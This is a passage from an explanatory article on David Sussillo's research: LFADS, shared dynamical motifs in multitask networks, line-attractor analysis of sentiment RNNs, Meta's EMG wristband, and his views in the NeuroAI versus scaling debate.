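W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, c sets each neuron's baseline, and the exponential keeps the rates positive. Backpropagation adjusts all the parts together to make the recorded spikes as probable as possible under these rates. A penalty limits how much information the encoder can pass on about each trial. The generator is the same for every trial, so it tends to learn the patterns they share and leave out random noise. If a starting state is not enough to explain a trial, for example because something unexpected happened halfway through, another network can infer inputs to the generator.

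Pandarinath, Sussillo and colleagues, including Shenoy and Abbott, tested LFADS on recordings from monkeys and people in *Inferring single-trial neural population dynamics using sequential auto-encoders* (2018). In the main test, a monkey made more than 2,000 reaches, many of them around obstacles on a screen, while electrodes recorded about 200 neurons in its motor cortex. A linear decoder predicted the speed and direction of the hand more accurately from the firing rates estimated by LFADS than from smoothed spikes or from rates estimated by Gaussian process factor analysis, an established statistical method. LFADS could also combine sessions recorded months apart, even though the electrodes had picked up different neurons.

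The gain in decoding matters for brain-machine interfaces, which must infer intended movements from noisy signals in real time. It also suggests that LFADS removes noise without losing information about the movement, because LFADS wasn't trained on the hand data. It is weaker evidence that the generator works like the motor cortex, because a different dynamical system could produce equally good firing rates.

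### Networks that reuse parts of their solutions

Animals can do many tasks with the same brain, but researchers usually train a network on only one task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo trained single networks on 15 tasks common in animal research. In one task, the network had to remember a direction and then respond in that direction, and in another it had to respond in the opposite direction. Other tasks required it to sort stimuli into categories or ignore one of two signals. A rule input specified which task to do.

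The networks reused pieces of dynamics across tasks, and Driscoll and colleagues called these pieces dynamical motifs. For example, the networks used the same ring of nearly stable states for tasks that involved remembering a direction. Such a ring can store an angle much as a line attractor stores a running total.

Two tasks could have similar-looking rings without sharing one, so the team needed a test. They gradually blended the inputs u₁ and u₂ for two tasks:

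u = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found the network's fixed points at each step. If the relevant fixed points moved smoothly from one task to the other without changing their stability, the team counted them as one shared motif. The two memory tasks shared a motif by this test. The network had not been trained on blended inputs, so it had not been directly trained to make these smooth transitions. When the team compared an immediate response towards a stimulus with a delayed response away from it, the relevant fixed point jumped to a different place. This result is less conclusive, because another way of blending the inputs might avoid the jump.

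The motifs also predicted the effects of damaging a network. Silencing one group of units impaired the tasks with a delayed response and left the others largely intact. The fixed points for the response changed greatly, while those for an earlier stage of the same tasks barely moved.

The team tested whether networks could reuse motifs in a new task. They trained networks on every task except remembering a direction and responding in the opposite one. They then froze the recurrent connections and trained only a new rule input for the missing task, which the networks learned quickly. Networks first trained on just two tasks did about as well, provided that one task involved memory and the other an opposite response. Networks that had not practiced opposite responses learned much more slowly or failed.

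Sharing appeared in all 48 network designs the team tried, and even in large networks without noise, so a shortage of units probably does not explain it. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the networks have reusable parts because the tasks do. That brains work this way is still a prediction, as the study used only artificial networks. The prefrontal dispute is another reason for caution, since similar training methods can make networks of many designs agree with one another.

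### How far researchers can check the models

Researchers can also use trained networks to test methods that infer dynamics from recordings, because the networks' dynamics are known. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025), by Versteeg, McCart and colleagues including Pandarinath, Driscoll and Sussillo, tests methods such as LFADS this way. The benchmark generates artificial spikes from networks trained on the three-bit memory task, a set of cognitive tasks or the control of a simulated arm. Researchers then fit a model to the spikes and compare its dynamics with those of the original network.

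A good model should reproduce activity from trials it was not trained on, but Versteeg and colleagues warn that even a near-perfect match can come from the wrong dynamics. They therefore also check whether the model has features that the original network lacks and whether it has inferred the right inputs. Extra features can improve the match on new trials, so the model with the best match can be a worse explanation. A model can also reproduce a circuit's activity with hardly any dynamics of its own if the inputs it infers are complicated enough to produce that activity.

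If a method fails on a benchmark network whose solution is known, there is good reason to distrust it on a brain. Success is less informative, because a brain may differ from the test networks in ways that matter. Some of the benchmark's measures also work on real recordings, but the check on inputs usually does not, because experimenters rarely know all the inputs to the neurons they record. The prefrontal dispute remains unresolved for the same reason. Pagan and colleagues suggest recording many neurons at once and using LFADS or a similar method to estimate the selection vector under each rule. To trust that estimate, researchers would also need independent evidence about the inputs, such as recordings from the areas that send them.

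## Machine learning research, the Meta wristband and his views on AI

At Google Brain, Sussillo used fixed-point analysis on recurrent networks that performed practical tasks, such as processing text. He had no brain recordings to match, so he could judge an explanation by how well it accounted for the network itself. In 2018 he and Matthew Golub published FixedPointFinder, a software toolbox for finding and describing the fixed points of trained networks.

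### How a network judges a review

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams, Golub, Surya Ganguli and Sussillo studied how recurrent networks decide whether a piece of writing is favourable or unfavourable. They trained four types of network on each of three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. One was a plain recurrent network. The other three, the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the update gate network, have gates that control how much of the old state to keep.

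Such a network reads one word at a time. Each word x changes its state h by a fixed rule, and after the last word a weighted sum of the state gives the verdict:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The activity of single units looked hard to interpret, but the activity of the population as a whole was much simpler. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions captured about 90 per cent of the variation in the network's state over 1,000 test reviews. The state began near the middle of this space and drifted towards one end for a positive review and the other end for a negative one. Words like "amazing" and "horrible" pushed it in opposite directions, while neutral words hardly moved it.

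With the input set to zero, the team found about 500 approximate fixed points. These lay along a single curve that ran in the direction of the output weights, as they should if the network stores its verdict on a line attractor. The team then linearised the network around each point:

Δhₜ = AΔhₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

Here Δh is the displacement from the fixed point, and A and B are matrices of slopes for the state and the input. Because this network moves in steps, each eigenvalue λ of A multiplies its pattern of activity at every word. A pattern therefore lasts if λ is close to 1, whereas in the continuous equations for the prefrontal network it lasted if the eigenvalue was close to 0. If we follow only the longest-lasting pattern, a word that comes k words before the end shifts the final state by

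λᵏ (ℓ · Bx) r

The vector r points along the line, and ℓ determines how much of the word's effect on the network's state persists. The vector ℓ has the same function as the selection vector in the prefrontal network.

A pattern fades over roughly 1/|ln λ| words, which was about 1,000 words for the slowest pattern and about 100 for the next two. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. By the end of one, the slowest pattern still holds about 84 per cent of the first word's effect, while a pattern that fades over 100 words holds only 17 per cent. The first word therefore counts almost as much as the last, and the network in effect keeps a running total of positive and negative words.

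To see how much this explains, the team compared the networks with a "bag-of-words" model, which ignores word order and adds up a fixed score for each word. The table shows the percentage of test items each model classified correctly.

| Data | Bag of words | Plain | Update gate | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| IMDB | 88.5 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
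| Stanford | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 80.3 | 80.1 |

On IMDB, the bag-of-words model, which simply counts words, beat all four networks. On the Stanford sentences, only two networks beat it, by about half a percentage point at most. A running total explains so much partly because the task needs little else. On Yelp, however, the best network made over a third fewer errors than the bag-of-words model, so it must have been doing something besides counting.

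The linear description was also inexact. It predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10 per cent, but the errors built up over a whole review, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so the poor performance was due to the approximation and not to a limit of linear systems. The line attractor appeared in nearly every combination of network design and dataset, although the plain network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

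A running total gives the wrong result for phrases such as "not bad", and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the networks had some further mechanism for negation. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for it in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) and identified words that briefly change the effect of the words around them. Adding these effects to a bag-of-words model recovered more than 90 per cent of the networks' advantage. This is better evidence than the line attractor alone, because it led to a simple model that performed almost as well as the network.

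### What differently built networks share

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), the same five researchers studied how far a solution depends on the network's design. They trained thousands of networks on tasks from neuroscience, including a memory for separate bits and a version of the motion-or-colour task. The geometry of the activity (its shape in the space of all the units) varied a good deal with the design, but the arrangement of the fixed points and the routes between them was often the same. Neuroscientists commonly judge a model by how closely the geometry of its activity matches a brain's, so two networks that compute in the same way can get different scores. But all these networks had learned by similar training, so the caution from the prefrontal dispute applies too.

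In 2021 Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues analysed learned optimizers, which are networks that adjust the connections of other networks during training. They found that these optimizers had learned standard techniques such as momentum, in which each adjustment continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.

### How far the method reaches today's language models

Most of today's language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw information from the relevant earlier words. The stored record of those words grows with the text, and a transformer has no single state that it updates with each word. Fixed-point analysis does not carry over directly, because it needs a state of constant size and an update rule that could leave that state unchanged.

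In their 2026 survey, Al Mubasher and Awad group transformers with recurrent networks in one respect, because a transformer generating text can be described as a kind of recurrence. They also cover structured state-space models, a newer family that processes long texts by updating an explicit state. Fixed-point analysis should suit these models better than transformers, although it would still be difficult to apply when the input changes at every word.

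Researchers have developed other tools for transformers. One approach is to decode a model's internal representations to find out what information they contain and which of it the model uses. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, discussed this approach with Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. Sussillo and his colleagues achieved this for sentiment, and could also describe how each word changed the network's state and how long the change lasted. Nobody has a comparably complete account of a large language model, but the sentiment task had only two possible answers, and a bag-of-words model could nearly solve it.

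### A wristband that reads muscles

At Meta, Sussillo's team works with electrical signals from the muscles. To move a finger, the brain sends a signal through the spinal cord to motor neurons, which make muscle fibres in the hand or forearm contract. The contracting fibres produce electrical activity, which electrodes in a wristband can detect through the skin. This technique is called surface electromyography (EMG). The brain controls the muscles almost directly, as a member of the team explained on a Meta podcast (2026), so recording from them is also a way of reading the nerve signals that reach them.

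A neural network turns the recording into a command. Researchers train it on signals recorded while people make known movements, so that it learns to identify the movement from the signal. It can then recognise a pinch, for example, which the computer treats as a click. A camera can also track hands, but only when they are in view. Heise online's *Meta turns the wrist into a computer interface* points out that the wristband needs only tiny movements and works with the hand in a trouser pocket.

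The main difficulty is making the band work for someone new. People's arms differ, they make the same gesture in different ways, and the band's position shifts each time it is worn. Calibrating it for each wearer would help, but few customers would tolerate a long session. The team instead trained its networks on recordings from thousands of people, according to the abstract for a 2025 conference demonstration, *Demo: Meta Reality Labs neural wrist band*.

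Kaifosh, Reardon and the rest of CTRL-labs, the Reality Labs group that developed the band, published the results in Nature as *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (2025). They tested the band on people whose recordings were not in the training data, and who could see the computer's response and adjust to it. The median user wrote 20.9 words a minute by making handwriting movements without a pen, made 0.88 successful gestures a second and reached 0.66 targets a second when steering a cursor with the wrist. A 100-word message would take nearly five minutes to write, so the handwriting suits short replies better than long documents. Adapting the handwriting network to an individual improved its performance by a further 16 per cent, so training on thousands of people did not fully account for the differences between individuals.

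The Nature paper's full author list includes Sussillo among many members of CTRL-labs. He was more prominent on the February 2024 preprint, which Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's repository lists under Sussillo, Kaifosh and Reardon. This suggests he had a substantial role, but an author list cannot show which parts of the work were his.

Meta had demonstrated the band in 2024 with Orion, its prototype augmented-reality glasses. In September 2025 it began selling a version in the United States as the Meta Neural Band, which comes with the Meta Ray-Ban Display glasses and lets the wearer control them with finger gestures. The team also released more than 100 hours of recordings from 300 people. Scimex's *Could you swap your mouse and keyboard for a smart bracelet?* lists people with muscle weakness, paralysis or missing fingers among those future research might help.

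### The case for learning from brains

*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) is a manifesto for "NeuroAI", research that joins neuroscience and AI. Sussillo was one of its 27 authors, along with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern neural networks. With so many authors, the paper is evidence of a position Sussillo was willing to support, though he might have worded it differently.

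Zador and colleagues note that studies of the cat's visual system inspired the convolutional networks that transformed image recognition, and that research on animal learning inspired reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They add that computers could by then beat anyone at chess but still could not fetch the set from a shelf and lay out the pieces. Evolution has been refining the ability to act in an unpredictable world for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent and depends on those older skills. They argue that the step to human-level intelligence would be much smaller if AI could match the perception and movement of a mouse.

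They therefore proposed an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. The new test would compare an artificial animal's behaviour with a real animal's. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. The work would start with simpler animals, such as worms and flies, and much of it would take place in simulation. They also asked for public money to train people in both fields and build a shared computing platform.

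The argument also covered energy use. Training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. At that rate, the training used as much energy as some 70 brains do in 80 years. The difference is less serious than it sounds, because millions of people can use a model once a company has trained it. Zador and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the brain's use of recurrent circuits to handle sequences. Engineers have no equally efficient way to train recurrent networks, so they rely on very large feed-forward ones.

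In his memoir, Sussillo compares a feed-forward network to an assembly line and the brain to "a bustling conversation", in which information keeps looping back. He credits recurrence with much of the brain's adaptability and computing power. That is a good reason to use recurrent networks as models of brains, as he does in his own research. It doesn't show that AI needs them, because an engineer can achieve the same ability in another way.

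Keating and Sussillo discussed this question in a March 2026 interview. According to the episode notes, they covered how recurrent networks differ from transformers, whether the field has locked itself into transformers running on graphics chips, whether studying the brain might be the only way past AI's present limits, and why larger transformers would not be enough to produce consciousness. Keating worded the notes and the episode's emphatic title, so they are a better guide to the subjects discussed than to how firmly Sussillo holds each view.

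The worry about lock-in has some support. Graphics chips do many similar calculations at once, which suits a transformer because it can process all the words of a training text in parallel. A standard recurrent network has to process them one at a time. Al Mubasher and Awad describe a similar bias in favour of backpropagation as a case of the "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds because it suits the available hardware. The same chips are poorly suited to brain-like methods that make sparse, local changes. A rival method could therefore lose out without being a worse idea, but someone still has to show that it would do better on hardware that suited it.

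Consciousness is harder to argue about, since scientists have no agreed test for it. Some theories require feedback like the brain's, so under those theories making a feed-forward network larger would bring it no closer to consciousness. Transformers are harder to classify, because a language model takes in each word it has produced before choosing the next. The interview also covered "More is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson's argument that large systems have properties nobody could predict from their parts. If consciousness is such a property, size might matter, and a sceptic about scale would have to explain what else is missing.

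Sussillo gives no view on AI risk, alignment or regulation in his interview with Huggett, and the notes to his podcasts with Keating and Keen On don't mention one.

### The case for scale

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known version of the opposing argument in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, which Keating also raised with Sussillo. Sutton reviewed decades of AI research and concluded that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human insight. Recurrent networks, Sussillo's specialty, fit this pattern. Language researchers relied heavily on them until they were replaced by transformers, whose architecture is less like the brain's. The wristband fits it too, because its makers got it to work for new users by collecting more data instead of modelling how the nervous system controls the hand.

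Kim Stachenfeld, who works in neuroscience and AI at Google DeepMind and Columbia, told Middlebrooks (2024), in *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, that neuroscience-inspired AI is not really what is going on. In 2022, Zador and colleagues described language models as poor at some kinds of reasoning and short on common sense, and noted that a growing number of AI researchers doubted that scale would fix such problems. Transformers have since become much better at reasoning through larger models and more training, with little help from biology. This progress does not show whether a machine could pass for a beaver, which is a different kind of ability.

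On the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Richard Sutton*, 2025), Sutton argued that language models are a dead end because they cannot keep learning on the job as people and animals do. This is close to one of the criticisms in the NeuroAI paper, but he proposes a better general learning method, which need not copy the brain's circuits.

Others dispute that transformers are so unlike brains. In *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins*, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada argued to Carroll (2026) that human and machine thinking are akin. *Thinking about Thinking* (2025) argues that transformers show how a network can place each word in the context of what came before, and that brains use a similar process. If so, neuroscientists can learn something from transformers, even though the design drew little on neuroscience.

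In Keen On's *From Orphanage to Google Brain*, Sussillo calls it neuroscience's "big dirty secret" that "we don't really understand much" in the ways people would like, which leaves engineers few principles to borrow. In October 2026 he talked to The Transmitter about where neuroscience and AI might meet again. According to the magazine's caption, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still have secrets to offer AI in the long term. His own career provides much more evidence for the short-term claim. LFADS and the prefrontal model both used machine learning to study brains, while neither FORCE learning nor anything else he took from neuroscience has become a standard part of large AI systems.
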